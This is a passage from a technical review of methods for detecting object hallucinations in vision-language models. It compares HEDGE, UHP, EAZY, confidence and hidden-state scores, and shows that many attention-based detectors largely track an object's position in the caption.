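Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) compare resampling with altered images more directly in *HEDGE*. For each question about a medical image, the model gives one answer at a low temperature, which makes it strongly favour its most probable words. It then gives two sets of more varied answers, $n$ for the original image and $n$ for versions distorted by small rotations, shifts, colour changes and added noise. The researchers group all the answers by meaning and then compute three scores.

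RadFlag, an existing score for medical models, is the share of new answers to the original image that disagree with the first one. This is the closest of the three to resampling a caption and counting how often an object is missing. The second score is semantic entropy, also computed from the original image only. The third, called VASE, uses the distorted images as well:

$$\text{VASE} = H\big(\operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{s} + \alpha(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}'))\big)$$

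Here $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{s}'$ are the distributions of answers over meanings for the original and distorted images, $H$ is the entropy, and $\alpha$ is 1. A high value on any of the three scores suggests a hallucination.

The table gives the AUROCs for $n = 10$, with the default prompt and with a contradiction model grouping the answers. VQA-RAD contains questions about radiology images, and KvasirVQA-x1 about endoscopy images.

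| Questions | Model | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | LLaVA-Med | 74.6% | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| VQA-RAD | MedGemma | 66.7% | 68.9% | 71.2% |
| VQA-RAD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| KvasirVQA-x1 | LLaVA-Med | 78.2% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| KvasirVQA-x1 | MedGemma | 62.5% | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| KvasirVQA-x1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.9% | 86.6% | 87.7% |

VASE beats semantic entropy by only 0.3 points on average in these tests, and Gautam and colleagues treat differences of one or two points as possible noise. The choice of model and question set matters far more than the choice of score. Distorted images helped most with very few samples. With one answer to the original image and one to a distorted version, VASE scored between 59% and 75% on Qwen2.5-VL, depending on the prompt and how the answers were grouped. Semantic entropy scored 50%, because a single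 answer has no spread to measure.

One reason for the small gain may be that a change under distortion can raise or lower VASE. Suppose eight of ten answers to the original image agree, and VASE is calculated from simple shares. If the distorted images give the same split, VASE is 0.65. If only four of ten still agree, it drops to 0.50, and the answer looks safer because it depends on the image. But if all ten original answers agree and two of the ten distorted images produce a new answer, VASE rises from 0 to 0.50, and the answer is penalised as unstable.

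### Statements and their opposites

*UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency on yes-or-no questions by turning each question into a statement and its negation, such as "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". The model judges both statements on ten altered versions of the image, then judges several rewordings of each statement on the original image. These judgements form four groups, one for each statement under each kind of change. For each group, one feature is the share of judgements that agree with the model's first answer. If that answer was "yes", judging a negated statement false counts as agreement.

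These shares can reveal a problem that rewording alone would miss. InstructBLIP-7B's hallucinated answers often came with high agreement on the positive statements and low agreement on the negated ones. The model was accepting both "there is a cat" and "there is no cat", which suggests that it tends to agree with whatever it is given.

The full detector is not training-free, because it feeds 14 such features into a classifier trained on labelled answers. Its results therefore don't show how well any one of the features would work with a simple threshold. But the paper also retests earlier methods, with these AUROCs on yes-or-no questions from the AMBER benchmark:

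| Score | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 64.2% | 73.9% | 67.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 59.1% | 76.1% | 58.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction model | 60.4% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| VL-Uncertainty | 54.7% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| UHP (trained on 14 features) | 78.0% | 84.5% | 81.3% |

Ezzati and colleagues passed every score through a trained classifier, so even the simpler methods relied partly on labels. The consistency methods mostly did worse than token probability, which needs no extra runs. This makes sense for resampling, because when the answer is one word, sampling it ten times gives a rough estimate of a probability the model has already computed exactly.

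### Blanking the patches behind an object

Blurring affects the whole image, whereas EAZY, the method that Che and colleagues propose, removes only the patches that a particular object seems to rely on:

1. Caption the image and list the objects.
2. For each object, find the five image patches that its word attends to most in layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5.
3. Replace the vectors of those patches with zeros and caption the image again.
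4. If the object is missing from the new caption, flag it as hallucinated.

In one photograph of a fruit stand, the model named apples and oranges that weren't there. Blanking 14 patches removed both from the caption, and the new caption correctly mentioned kiwis. Blanking only three of those patches, all showing part of a papaya, had the same effect. Under the logit lens, the three patches decoded to "apple" and "orange". Internal confidence would therefore probably have been high for both fruits, but the change in the caption exposed the mistake.

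The method usually blanks five patches that support an object and counts the object as hallucinated if it then vanishes from the model's answer. This relies on real objects usually covering many patches, so that enough remain after the blanking. A hallucinated object may depend on only a few patches that happen to look like it. However, small real objects can also vanish. An appendix to *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* shows this happening to a ball on the ground and to a microwave at the edge of the frame. The method also blanked more patches than usual for the microwave, because the word "microwave" takes three tokens.

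Che and colleagues tested detection on 200 COCO images that they had chosen because LLaVA reliably hallucinated objects in them. The captions contained 333 real and 284 hallucinated objects, so calling every object real would be right 54% of the time. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| Internal confidence | 62.6% | 72.2% |
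| EAZY | 78.8% | 78.4% |

EAZY caught about 73% of the hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged about 17% of the real ones, as calculated from the published precision and recall. It beat internal confidence by 16 points in accuracy but only 6 in AUROC. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold, and the one used for internal confidence evidently didn't suit these images. EAZY gives a yes-or-no verdict rather than a graded score, so it doesn't need such a threshold.

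The choice of images also matters, because hallucinations that appear reliably are likely to be ones the model assigns a high probability. That would explain why token uncertainty did no better than guessing here, when other studies found AUROCs of 64% to 72% on ordinary COCO photographs. The test shows that EAZY can catch hallucinations that token probability misses, but it doesn't show how the methods compare on a typical caption.

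Che and colleagues also used EAZY to correct captions, by blanking the patches behind every flagged object and captioning the image again. On 500 random COCO photographs, this reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.6% to 38.8%. On the 200 chosen images, blanking the patches behind the hallucinated objects reduced it from 100% to 31.7%. The second test was easier because it started from objects already known to be hallucinated, but the larger reduction also suggests that the chosen images suit the method unusually well.

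The appendix goes further and attributes 80% of hallucinations to misleading visual features, because only 20% of the hallucinated objects remained in the captions when the researchers added heavy noise to the images. But the noise also shortened the captions, and shorter captions mention fewer objects, whatever caused the hallucinations. As with resampling, an object that disappears may just have been left out. EAZY has the same problem, because any change to the input can change which objects a long caption mentions. Blanking five random patches would show how many objects disappear for that reason alone.

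### The cost of extra runs

Internal scores take almost no time once the caption exists, but consistency scores require the model to run again.

| Method | Extra work for the vision-language model |
|---|---|
| Resampling | one full caption per sample, so 10 captions for a standard error of up to 0.16 |
| Asking again | one short answer per object |
| VL-Uncertainty | five answers per question |
| HEDGE | 20 to 30 answers per question |
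| UHP | up to 30 judgements per question |
| EAZY | one full caption per object, or one for all objects together |

Ten captions generated one after another would take 19 seconds at the 1.9 seconds per answer that Lai and colleagues measured for LLaVA. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Comparing the answers' meanings adds more computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. In HEDGE, ten original and ten distorted samples plus the first answer make 210 pairs. Gautam and colleagues found that going beyond 10 to 15 samples of each kind improved the AUROC by at most one or two points.

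Asking the model again about each object takes the least compute when a caption has a few objects, because each answer can be a single word. EAZY can save time by blanking the patches for all objects at once, but removing one object's patches may then affect another object that depends on them. Testing the objects separately lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's corrected captions with a hallucination only from 38.8% to 37.8%, and it required several extra captions per image.

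## Why some absent objects are named with high confidence

Any detector that relies on the model's confidence depends on three premises:

1. The model is less confident when it names an object that isn't in the image.
2. The detector's score measures that loss of confidence.
3. Nothing else affects the score as much as the object's absence does.

If one of these fails for a particular object, the result can be a confident hallucination.

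The premises hold well enough for most of the detectors to beat guessing, but the published AUROCs imply that other influences on the scores are large. Suppose that a score, perhaps after some rescaling that keeps the order, follows one bell curve for real objects and another of the same width for hallucinated ones. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each curve and $\Delta$ is the distance between their centres, then

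$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The AUROC of 72.4% that Chen and colleagues found for NLL on LLaVA-1.5-7B gives $\Delta = 0.84\sigma$. An object's absence therefore shifts NLL by less than one standard deviation of the ordinary variation within each group, which comes from things like synonyms and the preceding words. About 20% of hallucinated objects would look safer than the median real object. For GLSim, with an AUROC of 83.5%, the shift is $1.38\sigma$ and the share is about 8%.

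A model's confidence also seems to be a better guide to its mistakes when the model is good at the task. *TruthLens* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested NLL on CLEVR, a set of questions about the colour, material and position of simple shapes in computer-generated scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.7% of them correctly, and NLL detected its few mistakes with an AUROC of 88.7%. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 43.4% correctly, and NLL did slightly worse than guessing, at 45.2%. On SpatialMQA, a harder set of questions about relative position, Qwen's accuracy was 36.9% and the AUROC of NLL was 59.9%. These results are for questions rather than captions.

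### The language prior and misperception

A model can name an absent object with high confidence because the text and the type of scene suggest it, a tendency called the language prior. The absent dining table in Park and Li's birthday photograph is an example. Once a caption mentions a birthday cake "on the", the word "table" is likely whatever the photograph shows. This can happen even when the model represents the image correctly.

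In misperception, the representation itself is wrong, as when the patches of the leather motorcycle seat resembled a handbag. A language model that receives such patches can describe them accurately and still name an object that isn't there.

The two routes affect different scores. The table below gives the results we expect from how each score works. Park and Li's two examples confirm the entries for the two parts of GLSim, but the other entries are predictions.

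| Score | Table suggested by a party | Handbag suggested by a leather seat |
|---|---|---|
| NLL and entropy | looks real if the preceding words make "table" likely | looks real if "handbag" is much more likely than other words |
| Internal confidence | looks suspect | looks real |
| GLSim, local part | looks suspect | looks real |
| GLSim, global part | looks real | looks suspect |
| Attention to the image (SVAR) | looks suspect if the model attends mainly to the text | looks real if the model attends to the seat |
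| Probability gained from the image | looks suspect | looks real |
| Share of resampled captions | looks real if most captions mention a table | looks real if most captions mention a handbag |
| Asking about the object directly | may look suspect, because the caption is gone | probably looks real |

Misperception is harder to detect with scores based on the image patches, because these scores measure visual evidence and the misleading patches provide it. Measuring how much the image raises an object's probability has the same weakness. If "handbag" has a probability of 0.60 with the photograph and 0.02 without it, the log-probability rises by 3.4, which looks like strong support. Asking the model again leaves the same patches in place, but blanking them, as EAZY does, can expose the mistake.

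NLL may do better in some of these cases. A patch that looks partly like a seat and partly like a bag can spread probability across several words, so that none of them gets much. Internal confidence can still be high if a single patch strongly predicts "handbag".

The language prior affects NLL and entropy most, as in the kitchen example, where "table" had a probability of 0.97 after "dining". It can also affect scores that compare the object with the whole scene. Many hallucinations probably involve both the language prior and visual resemblance. A dark rectangle on a desk may look only slightly like a keyboard, but a caption that has just mentioned a monitor makes "keyboard" the obvious name for it.

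### Sorting hallucinations with a blank image

Chen and colleagues separated hallucinations that depend on the photograph from those that the text alone can produce. Their procedure was:

1. Caption the photograph with greedy decoding and label the hallucinated objects.
2. Replace the photograph with a plain grey image, but keep the caption.
3. At each hallucinated object, find the token that the model now considers most probable.
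4. If it is the same token as before, class the hallucination as language-based. Otherwise, class it as image-sensitive.

Grey was used because it is closer to the average pixel value of photographs than black or white is. Earlier studies usually removed the image, but scores such as internal confidence cannot be computed without image patches.

In the invented kitchen, the model would probably still predict "table" after "dining" if it were given a grey image, so the table would count as language-based. If the motorcycle caption contained "next to a black leather" and the model's next word changed from "handbag" to "couch" when it was given the grey image, the handbag would count as image-sensitive.

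On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the five scores that use internal states (internal confidence, Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS) all detected language-based hallucinations better than NLL and entropy did, with AUPRCs 0.12 to 0.24 higher. On image-sensitive hallucinations, NLL and entropy matched the best of the five and beat some of them by up to 0.11. With all hallucinations together, the five scores led by only 0.04 to 0.10, so the usual overall comparison hides how much their advantage depends on the type of hallucination.

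The other models showed a similar pattern. On Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, NLL and entropy even detected image-sensitive hallucinations better than all five internal-state scores. This fits the explanation that misleading patches also distort the scores computed from them.

Part of the gap on language-based hallucinations comes from how they were selected. This group contains only words that are the most probable choice given the text alone. Such words will usually have a high probability with the photograph too, so the sorting rule selects hallucinations that NLL is bound to detect poorly. The result still confirms that the language prior produces hallucinations that NLL misses.

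The internal-state scores' advantage over NLL and entropy on language-based hallucinations does not prove that they check the object against the image. The object's position in the caption could also do better than NLL and entropy on these hallucinations, even though it contains no information about the image.

The photograph can contribute even to a "language-based" mistake, because the model wrote the earlier words of the caption while it had the photograph, and those words remain when the grey image replaces it. If the model recognised a birthday cake and wrote "a birthday cake on the", the photograph contributed to the hallucinated table through those words, even though the text alone is enough to predict "table".

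The image-sensitive group is more mixed. A model might infer a table from the balloons and guests in a photograph before the caption mentions any of them. Replacing the photograph with a grey image would remove those cues, so the table would count as image-sensitive even though the model misperceived nothing. A grey image is also unlike the images models normally receive, and this alone might change the prediction.

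Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that neither affects their claim about language-based hallucinations, because a word the model still predicts from such an unusual image can't depend much on the photograph. This is a good defence of that half of the experiment, but it doesn't show that the other half measures misperception.

The rule also considers only the most probable token, as these invented probabilities illustrate:

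| Absent object | With the photograph | With the grey image | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | table 0.97 | table 0.40, counter 0.35 | language-based |
| Couch | couch 0.45, sofa 0.42 | sofa 0.44, couch 0.43 | image-sensitive |

The grey image more than halves the probability of "table", but the table still counts as independent of the image under the rule. The couch changes class only because probability shifts slightly between two synonyms. A rule based on the change in the object's total probability would avoid both results, but it would need a threshold.

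The procedure can't serve as a detector on its own, because real objects pass the same test. After "a man riding a wave on his", the model will probably predict "surfboard" from a grey image whether or not the photograph shows one. The rule also depends on greedy decoding, since a sampled word may not have been the most probable one. Chen and colleagues therefore didn't repeat this experiment when they tested their other findings with sampling.

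### Confident errors in text-only models

Text-only language models have no image to misperceive, so they offer a simpler test of whether wrong answers come with low confidence. Researchers have tested this with factual questions, including some the model had already shown it could answer.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked the model each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, and kept the questions it answered correctly every time. They then put new text before each question, leaving the question unchanged. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, two students were taking a difficult test, and the text contained deliberate spelling mistakes. With the added text, some of the greedy answers were wrong.

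The researchers measured confidence in these answers in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones in a set with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the confident side of the threshold.

That range alone doesn't show that confident errors are a distinct type, because any imperfect measure leaves some errors on the wrong side of its best threshold. The stronger evidence is that the same questions tended to produce confident errors with both versions of the text. For Mistral-7B on the TriviaQA questions, with confidence measured by token probability, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 28% (the questions in both sets divided by those in either), compared with 5% for random sets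 of errors of the same size.

Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its wrong answers. About 20% of the original model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. After tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

The school project and the student test are slightly artificial, and the spelling mistakes were meant to cause errors. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested confidence with 56 prompts that were more ordinary and that human raters found neutral. Across these and several other styles of prompt, models wrongly answered 3% to 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly every time. For example, Llama-3.1-8B first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

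With the ordinary prompts, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset that Mistral-7B could answer, it got about 9% wrong, and about 40% of those wrong answers were confident by token probability. This implies a confident error on roughly 4% of the questions it could answer.

Simhi and colleagues also tested methods that withhold an answer when the model seems likely to be wrong. Methods based on certainty performed well on hallucinations in general but much worse on confident ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states performed only slightly worse on the confident ones, which suggests that the hidden states contain information the certainty measures miss.

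*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* define confidence with a threshold, while Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used repetition in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers to the same question. If all 16 had the same meaning and were wrong, they called it a self-consistent error. Unlike the tests by Simhi and colleagues, this one doesn't require the model to have answered correctly before, so it also counts errors that come from false information the model may have learned in training.

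Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods separated correct answers from each type of error. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | SciQ: answers vary | SciQ: same error every time | TriviaQA: answers vary | TriviaQA: same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 81.9% | 63.3% | 84.6% | 62.4% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 76.3% | 62.5% | 80.2% | 68.4% |
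| Semantic entropy | 88.2% | 46.1% | 92.3% | 52.2% |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 92.5% | 79.2% | 92.7% | 79.2% |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three training-free methods when the sampled answers varied, but it was close to chance when they agreed. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is at or near zero, so the error scores no higher than a correct answer and lower than correct answers that vary. Token probability also became much less useful when the answers agreed, although it doesn't measure agreement between samples directly.

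The trained classifier lost 13 to 14 points on Llama, so self-consistent errors are harder to detect even from the hidden states. Adding a classifier that used a second model's hidden states recovered part of the loss. On SciQ, for instance, it raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 79.2% to 86.6%. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. The larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

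Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 3 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen family and from 1 to 70 billion in the Llama family. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much less frequent, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. Suppose a small model makes varying errors on 30% of questions and self-consistent errors on 5%. If a larger model makes varying errors on only 10% and self-consistent errors still on 5%, the self-consistent share rises from one in seven errors to one in three. Resampling would then miss a larger share of the errors, even though the larger model is more accurate.

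### From factual answers to objects in images

The problem also affects captions, because neither NLL nor resampling can expose an absent object to which the model consistently assigns high probability. Most of the vision-language models in the detection studies are also instruction-tuned, and instruction tuning raised models' confidence in their errors in the text-only tests.

None of these three studies tested images, and Tan and colleagues explicitly left out the vision models in the Llama family. We therefore can't use the range of 9% to 43% to estimate how many hallucinated objects have a high probability.

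The idea of an error despite knowledge also needs a different test for images. A researcher could ask the model several times whether a photograph contains a table and keep the photographs for which it correctly answers "no" every time. The researcher would then find captions in which the model mentions a table in those photographs anyway, and measure the probability of the word. The earlier potted plant example partly fits this pattern, because the model mentioned the plant in its caption and then denied that it was there. This test would mainly find errors due to the language prior, because a model that misperceives a leather seat as a handbag would probably also answer the direct question incorrectly.

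The effect of model size is even less certain, because the studies of hallucinated objects cover a much narrower range of sizes than Tan and colleagues did. A larger model might also have a better vision encoder, which could reduce misperception without weakening the language prior. Text-only results can't show the net effect of these changes.

### Information that the output does not show

A model that confidently names an absent object may still contain information about the mistake. Its hidden state at the object word might differ between real and hallucinated objects even when the word's probability doesn't. In that case, it would be wrong to assume that the probability measures the model's uncertainty.

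Wu and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. Each model captioned 5,000 COCO photographs, and the researchers collected the last layer's hidden states for real and hallucinated objects. They fitted linear discriminant analysis on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%. This method finds the direction along which two labelled groups differ most relative to the spread within each group.

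The hidden states of real and hallucinated objects separated clearly in all three models, while NLL had AUROCs of only about 64%. The separation grew through the layers, with the largest increase between about 30% and 70% of the model's depth. Wu and colleagues suggest that these middle layers combine the words with the image, so that an object's hidden states come to match the image only if the object is real.

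The comparison is uneven because the analysis learned from labelled hallucinations and NLL did not. It shows that the hidden states contain useful information, but not that a training-free score could extract it. Some of that information may not concern the image, because a hidden state also reflects which word the model is writing and what came before it, and some objects are hallucinated more often than others. Wu and colleagues didn't test language-based and image-sensitive hallucinations separately, so the separation might be much weaker for misperceived objects.

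They explain the difference between the hidden states and NLL by the output matrix $W_U$, which turns a hidden state into logits. They take the vector $\mathbf{v}$ from the average hidden state of hallucinated objects to that of real ones, and calculate how strongly the matrix responds to it:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert W_U \mathbf{v} \rVert}{\lVert W_U \rVert_F \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

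Here $\lVert W_U \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the matrix. The ratios for the three models were 0.024, 0.020 and 0.015. Wu and colleagues conclude from these low values that the output matrix barely passes on the difference between real and hallucinated objects.

But almost any direction would give a low ratio. A hidden state in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers, and a random direction in that many dimensions has an expected ratio of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 0.016$. The measured ratio for LLaVA is higher than this, and the other two are also close to chance. So the ratios don't show that the matrix suppresses this particular difference.

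A simpler explanation is that NLL keeps very little of the output. The matrix turns LLaVA's hidden state of 4,096 numbers into about 32,000 logits, which generally retain nearly all of its information. NLL reduces these logits to the probability of a single word, which mainly reflects how well the word continues the sentence. A difference between real and hallucinated objects could be spread over thousands of other logits.

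The TruthLens detector fine-tunes the model to make the information readable. It uses a special token that the model almost never writes, such as the one LLaVA reserves for unknown words. At each object, the detector's score is the logarithm of that token's probability minus a constant. Training on captions of 4,000 labelled COCO photographs pushes the scores of real and hallucinated objects apart. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's captions close to the originals.

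On COCO, TruthLens reached an AUROC of 90.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 91.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 83.7% and 74.1% for GLSim. On Objects365, which wasn't used in training, it reached 77.9% and 71.5%. The score adds almost no work when the model writes a caption, but it requires fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the same token gave an AUROC of only 34.8% on LLaVA. Reversing the score's sign would give 65.2%, about the same as NLL.

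## How much of a detector's score comes from position in the caption

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in all six models they tested, most clearly in the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in InstructBLIP. Any quantity that steadily rises or falls as a caption gets longer will therefore differ, on average, between real and hallucinated objects, even if it contains no information about the image. Several of the scores described so far change with caption length like this, so some of their success may come from where an object's name appears.

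### Position as a detector

Chen and colleagues measured how well position works alone. They gave each object a suspicion score equal to the position of its first token, and also tried dividing this by the length of the caption:

$$s_{\text{pos}}(o) = t_o \qquad s_{\text{norm}}(o) = \frac{t_o}{T}$$

$t_o$ counts tokens from the start of the caption, and $T$ is the total number of tokens in the caption. The 60th token is near the end of a 70-token caption but only halfway through a 120-token one. The second version accounts for this difference but requires the finished caption. Neither version uses the image, the model's internal states or the meaning of the words.

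The table compares both versions with seven detection scores. The averages cover LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, InstructBLIP-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each captioning 5,000 photographs per dataset. Hallucinated objects are the positive class for AUPRC.

| Score | COCO: average AUROC | COCO: average AUPRC | COCO: AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Objects365: average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
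| NLL | 70.3% | 41.0% | 72.4% | 63.9% |
| Entropy | 71.9% | 42.2% | 73.4% | 64.4% |
| Internal confidence | 76.2% | 48.1% | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Contextual Lens | 73.2% | 43.4% | 79.3% | 61.8% |
| GLSim | 79.5% | 49.3% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| SVAR | 81.3% | 50.4% | 81.1% | 70.1% |
| PAS | 81.2% | 48.7% | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| Position | 79.7% | 45.5% | 83.4% | 66.0% |
| Position divided by length | 80.5% | 49.0% | 84.7% | 66.5% |
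| Guessing | 50% | 21.4% | 50% | 50% |

On COCO, only the two attention scores, SVAR and PAS, had a higher average AUROC than plain position, by about 1.5 points. SVAR adds up attention to the image, and PAS adds up attention to the earlier caption. On both LLaVA models, position divided by length beat all seven scores. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, where most of these methods were first shown to work, counting tokens does as well as the best of them.

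Position does less well on AUPRC, where internal confidence, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all beat its plain version. AUPRC depends more on the highest-ranked mentions, so these scores are probably better than position at finding the most obvious hallucinations.

Position predicts hallucinations less well in some settings. On Objects365, its AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 56.8%, compared with 71.5% for SVAR and 68.8% for internal confidence, so those two scores must reflect more than position there. But position is still a strong predictor for some newer models. On COCO, its AUROC was 78.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and 76.3% for InternVL3.5-8B, within two points of the best detector in each case.

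### Why attention changes along the caption

Attention scores drift with position partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose LLaVA-1.5's 576 image vectors, the prompt and other fixed tokens come to 600 in total, and a layer spreads its attention evenly over everything before the object:

| Caption tokens before the object | Attention to the image | Attention to the earlier caption |
|---|---|---|
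| 10 | 94% | 2% |
| 100 | 82% | 14% |

If attention to the caption rose and attention to the image fell with every new word, both SVAR and PAS would rank objects exactly by their position in the caption, whatever the photograph showed.

Attention is spread very unevenly across tokens, but its total is fixed, so each new token can reduce the share that goes to the others. *HaloProbe* reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to the image falls as the caption goes on, for both real and hallucinated objects. It falls steeply in the first ten layers but stays fairly stable in the last ten.

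Hoang-Xuan and colleagues found that all four shares of attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B's first layer, even that of the start marker, worked about equally well, scoring 83% to 84%. Position alone gives 83.4% on the same model, so all four may mainly reflect how much text the model has written.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, Chen and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.70 between position and four scores: SVAR, PAS, GLSim and Contextual Lens. NLL, entropy and internal confidence correlated only weakly with position. A score can correlate strongly with position without using it as a shortcut. If models name large objects first and small ones later, the visual evidence will be weaker for later objects, so even a perfect measure of this evidence would correlate with position.

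### Separating position from the image

Chen and colleagues ran three tests to separate these explanations:

1. **Removing or replacing earlier sentences.** Deleting the sentences before an object removes their content and also moves the object towards the start of the caption. Filler of similar length removes only the content, so the extra change from deletion is due to position.
2. **Using a blank image.** The researchers kept the captions and labels but recomputed every score with a plain grey image, the same kind they used to sort hallucinations. A score that depends on the photograph should now do no better than guessing.
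3. **Asking for small objects first.** The prompt told the model to describe the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see things before the most prominent ones. The main comparison used only objects that appeared in both the new caption and the original one.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B were:

| Score | Removing earlier sentences | Blank image | Small objects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | score rises, about 46% of it due to position | at or below guessing | no worse than position |
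| Entropy | score rises, mostly because of lost content | at or below guessing | no worse than position |
| Internal confidence | no change | at or below guessing | better than SVAR and PAS |
| Contextual Lens | score falls, about 20% of it due to position | just above guessing | better than SVAR and PAS |
| GLSim | score falls, about 67% due to position | just above guessing | better than SVAR and PAS |
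| SVAR | score falls, about 93% due to position | almost unchanged | close to guessing |
| PAS | score falls, about 98% due to position | almost unchanged | close to guessing |

The percentages describe the change in the score, not the share of the detector's accuracy that comes from position. If SVAR's suspicion score falls by 1.00 standard deviation when the earlier sentences are removed, but by only 0.07 when filler replaces them, position accounts for 0.93 of the fall, or 93%. The percentage doesn't show whether the object still has a higher suspicion score than a real object at the same position. The test also covers only objects from the fifth sentence onwards, where position has the most room to change.

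Position has the opposite effect on NLL. Moving an object earlier in the caption makes it look more likely to be hallucinated, so having a lot of text before it makes it look less likely. Since hallucinated objects tend to come late, this probably causes NLL to miss some of them and may be one reason it ranks low.

Replacing the photograph with a blank image gives the clearest evidence against SVAR and PAS on this model, because their AUPRC barely changed. Most of what they detect must therefore come from the text and its length. Internal confidence, NLL and entropy lost all ability to detect hallucinations in the same test, so these three scores do respond to the image, even though they rank lower in the benchmark. A score can respond to the image and still be a poor detector, as the leather seat that resembled a handbag shows.

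GLSim depends on position in the removal test, but it does little better than guessing with a blank grey image, even though every object keeps its original place in the caption. These results can both hold because a score can be sensitive to both position and the image. The grey image may disturb the similarities so much that the effect of position no longer shows.

When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked to mention small objects first, it hallucinated much earlier in its captions. This broke the usual link between position and hallucination, so the detectors that relied on position failed. The prompt is unusual, but someone who is blind might well ask for details that are easy to overlook.

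Of the seven scores, internal confidence does best on the three tests. It depends on the photograph, not on position, and still works reasonably well when the order of objects changes. But on ordinary captions from this model, its AUROC was 74.8%, compared with 84.6% for position divided by length.

The results vary between models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, SVAR and PAS again kept most of their performance with a blank image. SVAR did respond to the image on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, as did PAS on InternVL2-8B. The small-objects-first prompt also reduced performance less on these three newer models. The case against attention scores is therefore strongest for the older models, which researchers have used most.

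### Comparing attention at the same position

*HaloProbe* approaches the problem by comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same position. The difference in attention that SVAR relies on can then shrink or even reverse. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Mentions | Real objects | Their average attention | Hallucinated objects | Their average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
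| Early | 80 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Late | 20 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.12 |
| All | 100 | 0.26 | 50 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones both early and late in the caption. Overall, they receive much less, because most of them come late, when attention is low for every object:

$$\frac{80 \times 0.30 + 20 \times 0.10}{100} = 0.26 \qquad \frac{10 \times 0.32 + 40 \times 0.12}{50} = 0.16$$

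This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it can make a misleading score look useful. If every mention had the average attention for its group, treating low attention as suspicious would give an AUROC of 64%, even though it would rate every real mention as more suspicious than every hallucinated one at the same stage of the caption. Ignoring attention and treating late mentions as more suspicious than early ones would give 80%.

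The same reversal appears in real data. *HaloProbe* measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention on 5,000 COCO photographs in layers 5 to 18, averaged over the heads and the 20 most attended patches. Real objects received more attention overall, but at most positions in the caption, hallucinated objects received as much or more.

Repeated mentions complicate the comparison further. The model attends to the image more strongly when it first names an object than when it names it again. It also repeats real objects more often than hallucinated ones, so mentions of real objects include more low-attention repeats. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. This comparison is the most relevant to detectors, because most studies score only first mentions. It suggests that total attention to the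 image adds little information beyond position on this model. However, SVAR adds up attention over all 576 patches, while the researchers' measure uses only the top 20.

Attention can still be informative if a detector looks at each head in each layer separately, as the neural network that *HaloProbe* trains does. Its AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B was:

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position, repetition and first mention only | 81.7% |
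| Attention and output confidence only | 92.1% |
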